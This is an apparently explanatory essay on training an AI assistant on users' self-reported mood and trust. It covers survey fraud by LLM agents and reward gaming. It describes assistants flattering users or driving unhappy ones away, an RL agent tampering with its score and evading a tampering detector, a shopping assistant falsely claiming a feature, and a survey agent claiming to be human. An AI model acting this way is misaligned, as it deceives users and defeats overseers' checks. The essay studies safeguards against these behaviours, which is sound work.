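Suppose that 30 of the weekly assistant's users rate their mood at 30 and another 70 rate it at 70. The average is 58. A month later it is 63. Any of these changes could have produced the rise:

- *A changed state.* Users feel better, by 5 points on average.
- *A changed use of the scale.* Users feel the same but give a number 5 points higher. Health researchers call a change in what people mean by their answers *response shift*.
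- *A changed set of respondents.* Half of the unhappy users have left, and everybody who remains feels exactly as before.

The arithmetic for the users who left is

(15 × 30 + 70 × 70) / 85 = 62.9

Training an assistant on the average would therefore reward it for driving unhappy users away. Comparing each remaining user with her own earlier answer shows that nobody has improved. But this check fails when people leave because they have got worse. If 15 of the users at 70 fall to 30 and quit before the next survey, the remaining users still show no change. Drop-out can bias even a randomised trial if one version loses more unhappy people than another. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of the repeated users finished, which limits this bias but doesn't rule it out.

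Response shift is harder to detect. An assistant that keeps mentioning people in worse trouble might lead our user to rate an ordinary week 55 when she used to rate it 50. The developer could ask her to rate her first week again by today's standards. If she now gives that week 55 as well, her standards have probably changed. But she would give the same ratings if her mood had risen from 50 to 55 and she misremembered how she felt in the first week, much as Bem and McConnell's participants reported their new opinions as their old ones. The comparison with other people might also cheer her up, so that both her standards and her mood change.

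Evidence from outside the rating scale helps show whether people changed or only read the scale differently. Cheng and colleagues read the letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. They found that 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement, and a different reading of a seven-point scale cannot explain that gap. Kirk and colleagues let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The 44% who did so had reported much more sadness at parting (66 out of 100, compared with 36), so the ratings captured something real. But goodbyes were not significantly more common with relationship-seeking versions than with distant ones, which leaves some doubt about the 6-point difference in sadness.

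### Which changes count as learning?

A developer who knew that users' states had changed would still have to decide whether the assistant deserved credit. The numbers in Bob's example would also fit a man who hates his physiotherapy exercises at first and is later glad he did them. Carroll and colleagues stress that changing the story can reverse people's intuitions without changing the mathematics, so no formula that uses only the rewards can separate the good cases from the bad.

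One answer is to ask people beforehand which changes they would welcome. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Holding her to her first instruction respects a considered plan, but it also overrides an adult's choice about what she eats. People also cannot always foresee what they will value. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, add that people's goals may increasingly form within their relationship with an AI. If so, there may be no earlier preference that the system has not influenced.

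Asking people afterwards whether they approve of a change lets them use what they have learned, which helps when a pupil looks back on a course. But it also lets a successful manipulator win people's approval. Requiring approval both before and after avoids the mistakes of relying on either alone, but it rules out much ordinary education, since few people ask in advance to have their minds changed about politics or religion.

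How a model changes a person may matter more than when the person approves of the change. Krueger and colleagues say they do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public-health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, and that medical ethics distinguishes a free choice from one made under coercion or illness. On this view, a model may legitimately correct a false belief but not exploit loneliness. Some cases are still hard to judge, because a model can mislead someone by choosing which true statements to mention.

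Two assistants might each raise our user's trust from 40 to 53. One shows her that burglaries in her street have halved and lets her check the figures. The other mentions only good news, because it has learned that she then rates her weeks higher. Her weekly answers are identical in both cases, so a developer who wants to reward only the first assistant needs someone to read the conversations.

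## Careless, strategic and fake answers, and how to detect them

So far, everyone who has answered the weekly assistant has been a real person who read the question and answered sincerely. A widely used product would also collect answers from people who move the slider without reading, people who misreport on purpose to change how the assistant behaves, and programs posing as people. Survey companies have struggled with such answers for longer than AI developers, so much of the evidence comes from paid online surveys.

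### Careless answers

The usual check is to place a question with a known answer among the real ones. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, a study of how people judge political sources, included three sliders with instructions to answer 20, in a block that looked like every other block. A later question began like the ones around it but ended with an instruction to enter 73 to show that the participant was paying attention. Somebody who drags a 0–100 slider without reading has about a 1 in 100 chance of landing on 73.

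Multiple-choice checks are easier to pass by luck. *Judging the unseen*, a study of attitudes to defendants with brain injuries, asked three questions about the story participants had read, each with four options, and dropped anyone who got two or more wrong. A person who guessed every answer would get at least two right with probability

3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ ≈ 0.16

The rule removed only 6 of the 180 people. Requiring three right answers would have removed 54, but many of the extra 48 had probably read the story. About three-quarters of their mistakes were about whether the assault happened outside a theatre or somewhere else, such as a cinema or restaurant, a detail that a careful reader can misremember.

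The number of careless participants a researcher finds depends heavily on the check. *As warm as competent, really?* reports three attention checks that the same participants passed at rates of 99.85%, 82.61% and 88.16%. The first check alone would flag almost nobody as careless, while the second would flag more than one participant in six.

Response times are another clue. *Remote digital cognitive assessment for aging and dementia* flagged anyone who took less than 0.2 seconds to locate an object on the screen. A limit that low catches only implausibly fast responses. The weekly assistant would need a higher limit, which is hard to set because a user in her thirtieth week knows the three questions by heart and can answer them all honestly in four seconds. *A mental model of obesity* also looked for people who gave the same answer to every question on a page, and it asked for participants'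 age twice in different formats. Over 99% gave consistent ages. Age suits this check better than an opinion, which someone might honestly change between the two questions.

Removing careless users can do more damage than keeping them. Suppose that 80 of the assistant's users have a mood of 70 and 20 have a mood of 30, so the true average is 62. People who feel low may find it harder to concentrate, so say that 4 of the cheerful users and 8 of the unhappy ones move the slider at random this week, and that their answers average 50. If the developer keeps everybody, the average report is 62.8. If a perfect attention check removes all 12, it is

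(76 × 70 + 12 × 30) / 88 = 64.5

The check tripled the error because it removed mostly unhappy people. The dementia study used a gentler rule, under which participants who failed one check stayed in the study and lost only their data for that task. The assistant's developer could similarly ignore one week's answers instead of removing the user, although this would still discard more answers from bad weeks than from good ones.

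A "don't know" button lets people without an opinion avoid guessing. If Converse's model is right about the trust question, 30 of 100 users might have a firm opinion while 70 guess. If 50 of the guessers press the button, firm opinions make up 60% of the remaining answers instead of 30%. But the button is also the quickest way to finish, so some people with opinions will press it too. People with thoughts on both sides, like Zaller and Feldman's respondents, may also press it.

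The developer must also decide how "don't know" affects the assistant's reward. If the developer leaves those answers out of the average, the assistant can raise its average by leaving dissatisfied users unsure what they think. If they count as a bad week, the assistant gains by talking undecided users into an opinion.

### Why exaggerating pays

Attention checks do nothing about a user who reads every question closely and lies. Suppose three people share an assistant, and the developer sets its bluntness, from 0 to 100, to the average of what they ask for. Ann wants 40, Ben wants 50 and Cara wants 60. If all three are honest, the setting is 50. But if Cara knows how it works, she can ask for 90:

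(40 + 50 + 90) / 3 = 60

She gets exactly what she wants. Ann can respond by asking for 0, and Cara's best reply is then to ask for 100, which brings the setting back to 50. Neither can then do better by changing her request, but the developer sees requests of 0, 50 and 100 from three people who nearly agree.

Users can also use a mood slider to influence the assistant's behavior rather than to report how they feel. A user who wants gentler replies has a reason to report 10 after a blunt one and 100 after a gentle one, even if her moods were 45 and 55. With a million users, one person can move the average by at most 0.0001 points, so few would bother. Users have a stronger incentive to exaggerate when the assistant adapts to each person, or when many people exaggerate in the same direction.

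Using the median, the middle request, removes Cara's reason to exaggerate. The median is 50 whether she asks for 60 or 90, and asking for less than 50 can only move it further from what she wants. But the median also doesn't reflect how far anyone's true wish is from the middle, so the setting would still be 50 if Cara really wanted 90.

### The price of making honesty pay

Training a model is more complicated than adjusting a single setting, because replies differ in many ways at once. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who compare replies and care about how the trained model will behave. A training method is *strategyproof* if no rater can expect to do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. They show that two existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof.

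One of its examples has two raters. Suppose the first values only detail and the second only warmth. Reply A has half a unit of each, and reply B has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. The method picks the reply with the highest total value.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's true value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's true value | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Total if both are honest** | **1** | **0.75** |
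| First rater's value if she pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Total if she pretends** | **0.5** | **0.75** |

The first rater gets reply B by pretending to dislike something she doesn't care about. She gains 0.25 and the second rater loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one rater who claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody can destroy nearly all the value the group would otherwise have had, while gaining only a tiny amount herself.

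They also prove that full protection is expensive. With k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable total. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies a theorem from the 1970s, by Gibbard and Satterthwaite. It establishes that if three or more candidates can win, the only voting rule that never rewards dishonesty is to let one fixed voter decide. (Rules that involve chance allow slightly more, but the limit is the same.)

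Suppose the first of three raters always decides. She values reply A at 1 and reply B at 0.99, while the other two value A at 0 and B at 0.99. She picks A, for a total value of 1, although B would have given 2.97. This is a worst case, but when people broadly agree, following any one of them loses little value.

As a compromise, the paper proposes fitting a separate reward to each rater and taking the median weight for each feature, such as detail or warmth. To allow for uncertainty, the method chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible medians. Raters can still gain a little by lying because estimates from limited data are inexact, but quadrupling the number of comparisons from each rater halves the guaranteed limit on that gain. The guarantee holds only if the model can adjust each feature independently of the others. It can't in the example with two raters,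 because the only reply with more detail has no warmth.

The loss compared with the best policy is at most roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. More raters reduce the first term, because the median moves closer to the average, but increase the second. If the developer recruits four times as many raters, each must make sixteen times as many comparisons to keep the second term where it was. The weekly assistant is badly placed for this, with many users who each answer a few questions. The formula is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be much smaller, and these are theorems about idealised raters rather than tests on people.

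### Programs that pass for people

A program can now give answers that look careful and honest. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, ran 20 standard attention checks 300 times each on an AI agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that such checks fail because researchers designed them to catch inattention and misunderstanding, and a language model follows instructions well.

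The agent also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model and very hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. When asked whether it was human, it always claimed to be. Its answers to a set of questions about enjoying thought were almost perfectly consistent, scoring 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, though it scored only 0.49 on another set. A developer who gives more weight to consistent users, as some methods for noisy raters do, could end up giving the most weight to programs.

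Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that the agent was given the surveys it completed, whereas a fake participant on a commercial platform would first need an account, a believable history and a way past checks on devices and behaviour. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can test his claims. *PNAS*, which published his study, rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it.

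Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a preprint that Prolific also funded. The preprint's detector flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, and about 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). In a trial where the team knew which surveys AI had completed, the detector caught all 125 of them and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But Westwood pointed out that outside researchers cannot use it. The poor quality of the flagged responses suggests that they came from old-fashioned scripts, since the chatbots that the team tried on the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure.

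*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful estimates, because the team first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who completed the survey in person. Some tests were worthless because they failed so many of these people. Five tests separated people from programs well, but the ordinary attention check was not one of them. One of the five used typing patterns, and others used text that only software would read.

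Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five. Failure rates on the seven platforms ranged from 6% on Prolific, not significantly different from the in-person rate, to 41% on MTurk. This supports both Rothschild and colleagues' view that a well-run platform can keep most programs out and Westwood's warning where screening is weak. However, some of the failures may be people who pasted in text, so the 41% may not all be programs.

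Every agent built without knowledge of the tests failed. One designer who knew all the tests and could practise on them built an agent that was never caught, although it did not attempt the fifth test. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent is too slow and expensive to make money from surveys. That would not deter somebody who wants to change what an AI model learns rather than earn money.

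Fake answers can also change a survey's conclusions. Responses that failed the tests had a higher average rating for how ethical it is to use AI in surveys, at 2.47 compared with 1.04 for the rest. When the researchers removed the failed responses, MTurk's average fell from 2.33 to 1.22 and was no longer significantly different from the average for people tested in person.

Some survey participants are real people who get help from a language model. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users reported using language models for some of their survey work. One of the researchers, Janet Xu, first heard of the problem from a colleague who had noticed that open-ended answers were longer, tidier and suspiciously nice. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study in which 45% of participants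 copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Users of the weekly assistant would already have a language model open, and if one of them asked it to describe her week for her, the model would be writing its own feedback.

The opposite mistake is to treat real people as bots. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research which found that apparent bots are often people abroad who speak little English and fill in surveys for money. Their answers may be useless to a survey of Americans, but developers of an assistant with users around the world have good reason to collect answers from people who write poor English.

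### Coordinated false feedback

A few false answers matter most when the honest ones are nearly balanced. Westwood analyzed seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) gives the cost as five cents per fake response, or $2.60 for 52. The agent that evaded detection cost $6.23 per response, which would bring the total to about $324. The calculation assumes that the fake respondents get into the sample, which is unlikely in polls that choose people at random from phone numbers or addresses.

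Training can amplify a small bias of this kind. Suppose honest users are evenly split between two replies, and 3% of answers are fake and always choose the first. The first reply then gets 51.5% of the votes, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward that is higher by ln(0.515/0.485), or about 0.06. With the drift penalty (β) set to 0.1, a policy that optimally balances reward against drift would give that reply about 65% of the time instead of 50%. If honest users strongly preferred the other reply, the same fake answers would change little.

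Coordination is hard to detect from single answers, because each may be plausible on its own. Rothschild and colleagues describe platforms that instead track accounts over time and look for unusual patterns across many surveys. An AI developer could do the same, but real users also coordinate. If thousands of people dislike an update and encourage one another to say so, their feedback will arrive suddenly and look similar, and a filter for coordinated feedback might discard it.

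### Paying for truth that nobody can check

A developer could try to make honest answers pay better instead of trying to detect false ones. This is easy when an answer can be checked later, as with a weather forecast, but hard when someone reports a mood. *Peer prediction* pays people according to how well their answers help to predict somebody else's. If one user finds a reply misleading, another user is more likely to find it misleading too, so an honest answer improves the prediction and earns more on average. The developer needs to know in advance how people's answers are related. Reports of mood may hardly be related at all, since one user's bad week does little to predict a stranger's.

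Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removes the need for the organiser to know this. Everyone gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns

score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is an average (the geometric mean) of everybody's predictions. If 30% of users answer that most people can't be trusted, but users predicted 20%, that answer earns ln(0.30/0.20) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41. The opposite answer, which 70% gave and users predicted at 80%, earns ln(0.70/0.80) ≈ −0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

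This scoring method favours honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose everyone agrees that the share of wary users is equally likely to be 10% or 40%. A wary user should then give the 40% figure a probability of 0.8, and so expect 34% of users to be wary. A trusting user should expect 22%. The wary user therefore believes that others underestimate how common her view is, and that reporting it will earn a positive score. With many honest users, her expected score is about 0.17 for telling the truth and −0.12 for claiming to be trusting, even though she believes she is in the minority.

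The argument requires everyone to start from the same beliefs about the population and to update them correctly. It also assumes that the others answer honestly; if they don't, honesty is not always the best response. *Collective Revelation* adds that such results treat people's opinions as independent draws from a distribution that they all know. This assumption is a poor fit for users who talk to the same assistant every day. If the assistant tells them that hardly anybody is wary, they will predict fewer wary answers, and anyone who reports being wary will earn a bonus, sincere or not.

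The Bayesian truth serum has had some success in tests. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so the researchers could detect false claims. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise invented items, and people whose pay depended on their score made fewer such claims.

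John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, tested incentives for honest answers on a subject that people have reason to hide. In an anonymous survey, they asked over 2,000 psychologists about their own questionable research practices. The incentives increased admissions, and did so more for practices that respondents considered harder to defend, as one would expect if they had been hiding those most. John and colleagues also combined the admissions with respondents' estimates of how common each practice was and how honestly others would answer. For some practices, the resulting estimate of prevalence approached 100%.

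Respondents can't work out their own scores while answering, because the scores depend on everyone else's answers. The psychologists may therefore have responded to the promise that honesty would pay more than to the formula behind it. Lehmann (2024) reviews such mechanisms and finds that most are too complex to explain easily to participants, which makes them hard to test. Lehmann suggests that simpler ones may be more practical.

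Even a perfect incentive only gets people to report what they believe. Bem and McConnell's participants sincerely misremembered their earlier opinions, so paying them to be honest would have produced the same wrong answers. The man converted to conspiracy theories by his feed would also receive the full reward for reporting his new beliefs. Payment creates another problem for the developer by attracting people and programs that fill in surveys for money.

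### Correcting for how people use the scale

Two users can be honest and attentive, feel equally well and still choose different numbers. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, address this with *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. One vignette, from a set about having a say in government, describes a woman who lacks clean drinking water and supports an opposition candidate who is likely to win. King, in *Anchoring Vignettes*, recommends the approach for ideas that people can define only by example, such as freedom or health. Mood may well be another such idea.

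The weekly assistant might describe Tom, who has slept badly but enjoyed dinner with friends, and Una, who has had a week with no troubles at all. Two users rate both characters and themselves:

| | Tom | Una | Herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Second user | 20 | 60 | 60 |

Both users report 60, but the first places herself halfway between Tom and Una, while the second places herself level with Una. If they understand the stories the same way, the second user is happier but uses lower numbers for the same level of happiness.

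The correction also assumes that people judge themselves by the same standards they apply to the characters. A user who hides her own low mood to avoid sounding gloomy has no reason to hide Tom's, so her self-rating stays too high even after the correction. Vignettes take time to answer, and a careless user can rate Tom as carelessly as she rates herself.

Asking about Tom again can help distinguish a better mood from a changed use of the scale, a problem discussed in the last section. If our user's rating of her own week rises from 50 to 55 and her rating of Tom's also rises by 5, she has probably started using higher numbers. But the assistant can change how she sees Tom. If it spends a month warning her that bad sleep ruins people's lives, she may lower his rating from 50 to 40 while her own stays at 50. The assistant then gets credit for a 10-point improvement in the corrected score.

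## Checks on the training run and the release

Attention checks, payments for honesty and vignettes aim to improve people's answers. A developer can also check for gaming later, in the reward, during the training run or when deciding whether to release a model. Researchers have tried several of these later checks on simulated users and a few on people.

### A question outside the reward

A *held-out measure* is a measurement of the same state that the developer never uses in training. The weekly assistant might train on "How is your mood now?" and separately ask users how cheerful they feel. Suppose the developer randomly gives 2,000 users the newly trained assistant and another 2,000 the old one. A month later, the trained-on rating is 6 points higher with the new assistant, but the held-out rating is only 0.5 points higher. If answers to both questions have a standard deviation of 20, each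 difference has a standard error of

20 × √(1/2,000 + 1/2,000) ≈ 0.63

The held-out difference has a plausible range of about −0.7 to 1.7, so it could easily be zero. The 6-point difference is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between the two differences suggests that the assistant has learned to raise the answer to one question without improving people's mood.

The held-out rating can rise less than the trained-on rating even without reward gaming, because some questions respond less than others to a real change. The developer can measure this difference in users whose lives improved for reasons unrelated to the assistant. For example, suppose getting damp repaired at home raises the trained-on rating by 6 points and the held-out rating by 4. If the trained-on rating also rises by 6 points after training, a real improvement should raise the held-out rating by about 4 points, and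 a rise of 0.5 is much too small.

A held-out measure cannot reveal a bias that it shares with the question used in training. For example, a compliment given just before both questions may raise both answers. Evidence other than self-reports is better, such as whether the user is sleeping more or what a friend has noticed. The StayWell trial's separate questionnaires were a partial check, since they were self-reports too.

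The measure also becomes less reliable if the developer uses it to choose releases. Suppose the developer trains ten versions every few months and keeps the one with the highest held-out score. Training never uses that score, but selection still favors versions that happen to flatter people into giving higher answers, much as it spread cooperation among the programs in Krueger and colleagues' game. The winning score will also be inflated by chance. With 2,000 users per version, each average has a standard error of 0.45, so the best of ten equally good versions will score about 0.7 points above average. Testing the chosen version on new users would reveal the effect of chance, but not of flattery, because the version would flatter the new users too.

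Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, show that a check can fail badly once it becomes part of training. Their program collected apples in a 3D game. The distance between two blocks in the game recorded its score, so it could also raise the score by pushing the blocks, which they call tampering. An ordinary reinforcement-learning program tampered in 78% of episodes. The team trained a detector that missed no tampering in a test on a separate program of the same kind. They then trained a new program with the detector's output as a penalty in the reward, and ended any episode in which the detector was more than 50% sure of tampering. The new program still tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it escaped detection by going back and forth between the blocks and moving each a little at a time.

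Uesato and colleagues suggest that developers could use a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. A held-out measure can serve the same purpose, and it stays reliable longer if developers use it only to block releases, because a pass or fail gives them less information than a ranking of models. A second measure, used only for occasional audits and never to choose a model, would show whether the first still works.

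### Asking again weeks later

Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer at least one optional mode built for users' long-term well-being. Developers would ask consenting users for follow-up reports days or weeks after a conversation. They would first use the answers to evaluate models, and train on them only after validating them. For studies, Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, along with questions about the particular decision. What happened to the tampering detector is a reason to repeat the validation after training begins, since answers can be accurate until a model is rewarded for them.

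Delay also makes it harder to tell which reply deserves the credit. They describe three training signals, in order of increasing cost:

- *Features of each reply:* score whether it helps the user to tolerate uncertainty, consider another person's view, or feel supported without being told she is right. Researchers would first have to show that these features lead to better outcomes.
- *Predicted outcomes:* train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, and use the predictions as extra reward along the way.
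- *Compared outcomes:* collect reports about whole conversations and favour those that ended in less regret or greater clarity.

For the second signal they point to *potential-based shaping*, which rewards changes in the prediction and corrects the total when the outcome arrives. Suppose the predictor expects our user's mood next week to be 50. It lowers this to 45 when the assistant warns her about the damp and raises it to 60 when she has a finished letter, and a week later she reports 64. The rewards are

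(45 − 50) + (60 − 45) + (64 − 60) = 64 − 50 = 14

The predictions in the middle cancel out, so the assistant gains nothing by inflating them. But if the person ignores the follow-up, the last prediction has to be used in place of the outcome, and the assistant then gains by inflating that prediction.

Follow-ups need a great many users. Suppose one version of the assistant raises mood two weeks later by 1 point more than another, with the same standard deviation of 20. The developer needs about 6,300 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 2% of people respond, the developer must ask more than 300,000 users of each version.

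Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be noisy, sparse and biased, and that collecting them could encourage surveillance. But they argue that developers already optimise for engagement and retention, which also have long-term effects on people's lives but aren't audited. They therefore ask for a small number of optional reports with strong privacy protection. This is a good argument against treating engagement as the safe choice, but it doesn't show that any particular follow-up is accurate enough to train on. People who volunteer may also differ from those whom flattery harms most.

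Critics also worry that a mode built for people's own good would be paternalistic. In the proposal, users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it gives a reason connected to the users' stated goals, and they can overrule it. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want those audited too. Somebody must also decide before training starts which outcomes count as well-being, and users don't make that decision by choosing a role. The paper argues for building such a mode but reports no trial of one.

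### Simulating the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, avoid the wait by simulating what happens next. A rating given at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen, and the assistant may have made her too hopeful. In their method, a language model called the world model predicts the result of her decision, and she rates the conversation only after seeing that result:

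immediate rating = benefit she expects from what the assistant told her

hindsight rating = benefit she sees in the simulated result

The world model can be wrong, but if its input excludes the assistant's claims, its errors don't favour the reply with the most optimistic claims.

They tested this mainly with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. A customer who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Llama 3.1 70B played the customers, predicted the results and supplied the ratings used to train two smaller Llama models. With immediate ratings, customers' reported satisfaction rose during training while their actual benefit fell below zero. In one example,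 the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, though none of the three did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

The team then randomly assigned 200 people to a mock shop with one of the two trained assistants. Participants rated it before and after they learned whether their purchase met the requirement:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
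|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

A developer looking only at the first row would have no reason to prefer either assistant. The other three rows strongly favour the one trained with hindsight. The benefits partly carried over to other tasks. The hindsight-trained model also did better on a test of made-up facts (0.50 against 0.43), but the gap on a sycophancy test was small (0.667 against 0.700, where lower is better).

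Shopping suits the method because a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. To predict our user's mood next week, the world model would probably need the assistant's messages to her as input, and the same reassuring language might then skew its predictions. Hindsight also corrects a user's false expectations, but not standards that the system has changed. Liang and colleagues treat the user's preferences as fixed, but if a system had turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he would approve of the consequences in hindsight. They also acknowledge that situations with many stages would need more adaptive simulations.

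### Penalising a change in preferences

To deal with altered standards, a developer can penalise the alteration itself. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed this two years before the paper about Bob. They train a model on records of what people were shown and what they chose, and use it to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. They do this before any real user meets the recommender. Training then maximises the sum of three judgements of the same recommendations:

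score = value to the user as she is now + value to the user as she was at the start + value to the user as she would be after random recommendations

The last two terms act as a penalty. A recommender that changes the user may gain on the first term, but it loses on the others if her original self, or the self that random recommendations would have produced, would have disliked what it showed her. The experiments gave all three terms equal weight and used simulated users throughout:

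| Whose preferences judge the recommendations | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The user at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The user after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the first figure, which measures engagement, by 30%. The paper calls this cost slight, but a company might not.

Those results relied on the simulated users' true behaviour. Training with the learned prediction model worked nearly as well, but the model was inaccurate when used to evaluate a manipulative recommender. For one trained without the penalty, it estimated the score in the last row at +1.48, when the true score was −1.83. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so it could help a developer choose between two versions, but its estimate for a single version could make a manipulative recommender look safe. The researchers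 also designed the simulated users so that manipulation would be rewarded, and real people's preferences may change in more complicated ways.

What counts as influence depends on the baseline. A simpler penalty could equal the distance between our user's trust rating and a baseline. Her rating starts at 40 and would have risen to 46 without the assistant, because her neighbours were kind. With the assistant, it reaches 53. The penalty is 13 if the baseline is her starting rating and 7 if it is the rating she would have reached without the assistant. If a fraud would instead have lowered her rating to 30, but the assistant prevents it and her rating stays at 40, the first baseline gives no penalty. The second gives a penalty of 10, even though the assistant protected her.

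Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. A chatbot has no good equivalent, since random replies would be nonsense. Carroll and colleagues also expect any list of safe changes to be incomplete, so their method will penalise some harmless or helpful influence too.

### Rating a reply the assistant didn't send

Uesato and colleagues begin with a personal assistant, similar to the weekly assistant, that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is and learns to make her rate it more generously. Their remedy, *decoupled approval*, separates the reply that might influence her from the reply she rates. On each turn, the policy draws two replies independently, sends her one, and asks her to rate the other. Only the rating of the unsent reply affects training.

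Suppose our user would give plain advice a 6 and a compliment a 4, but receiving a compliment makes her add 5 to whatever she rates next. In ordinary training, plain advice scores 6 and a compliment scores 4 + 5 = 9, so the assistant learns to pay compliments. With decoupling, let q be the share of turns on which it sends a compliment. The average scores become

plain advice: 6 + 5q

compliment: 4 + 5q

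Plain advice stays 2 points ahead however often the assistant flatters her. The boost adds noise to training but favours neither reply on average.

In the apple game, switching from ordinary rewards to approval of each move cut tampering from 78% of episodes to 18% with one learning method and 26% with another. Decoupling reduced these figures further, to 6% and 12%. A program that could not corrupt its score also registered tampering in 6% of episodes, so 6% was about as low as possible. The approval came from software that had learned the game from its true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can judge moves accurately.

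The mathematical guarantee holds only if the influence raises all ratings equally. If the assistant persuades our user that compliments are good for her, she will rate compliments higher but plain advice the same, and decoupling will not remove the bias. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations.

The method also works better for approval than for self-reports, because our user can judge a reply she never received but can't report the mood it would have put her in. A developer could have her assess unsent replies and use her mood ratings only for evaluation. Somebody who hasn't been talking to the assistant could also rate the unsent replies, but would know less about her life.

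### Keeping some users on the old model

Most of these checks require an estimate of what would have happened without the new training. A developer can get one by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the unchanged model. Good weather, bad news and boredom with the survey affect both groups. If both groups keep answering at similar rates, differences between their average reports therefore come from the model or from chance.

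A simple comparison cannot tell whether people have changed or only their reports have. To get closer, the developer can also randomise which model talks to each user just before the weekly questions. With invented averages, the result might be:

| Model used during the month | Old model asks | New model asks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 58 | 63 |
| New | 59 | 64 |

People who use the new model for a month and are then surveyed by it report a mood 6 points higher than people who use and are surveyed by the old one. Having the new model ask the questions accounts for 5 of those points, even among people who have never used it before. Those 5 points could reflect a brief lift in mood or a bias in the answers, but not a better month. The remaining point comes from the month's use, but it could reflect a change in how people use the scale, so the developer would still need held-out measures.

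The unchanged group should keep the original model across several releases. Suppose each of four updates raises users' trust by 1 point. With 2,000 users per group, a test of one update has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the developer might well dismiss every change as noise. If each test compares the new model only with the one before it, the developer would miss the total change of 4 points, which a comparison with the unchanged group would show.

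Random assignment means that some users miss improvements for months, and the developer can't ethically withhold an important safety fix. Users may also affect the comparison by talking to one another or trying other assistants. Meta's trial of training on heart reactions shows that random assignment is practical on a large product, though it didn't measure changes in people's outlook.

### How much a small weight can do

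Capping the weight of the self-report signal limits the damage if the other checks fail, as a lower weight did with Meta's goodbyes. But a cap can be misleading, because a signal's influence depends on its spread as well as its weight. Suppose an expert score has a weight of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1 across possible replies, while predicted mood has a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 20. Mood then contributes a spread of 2 to the total reward, and the expert score only 0.9. The developer has to put both signals on the same scale for the weights to reflect their relative influence.

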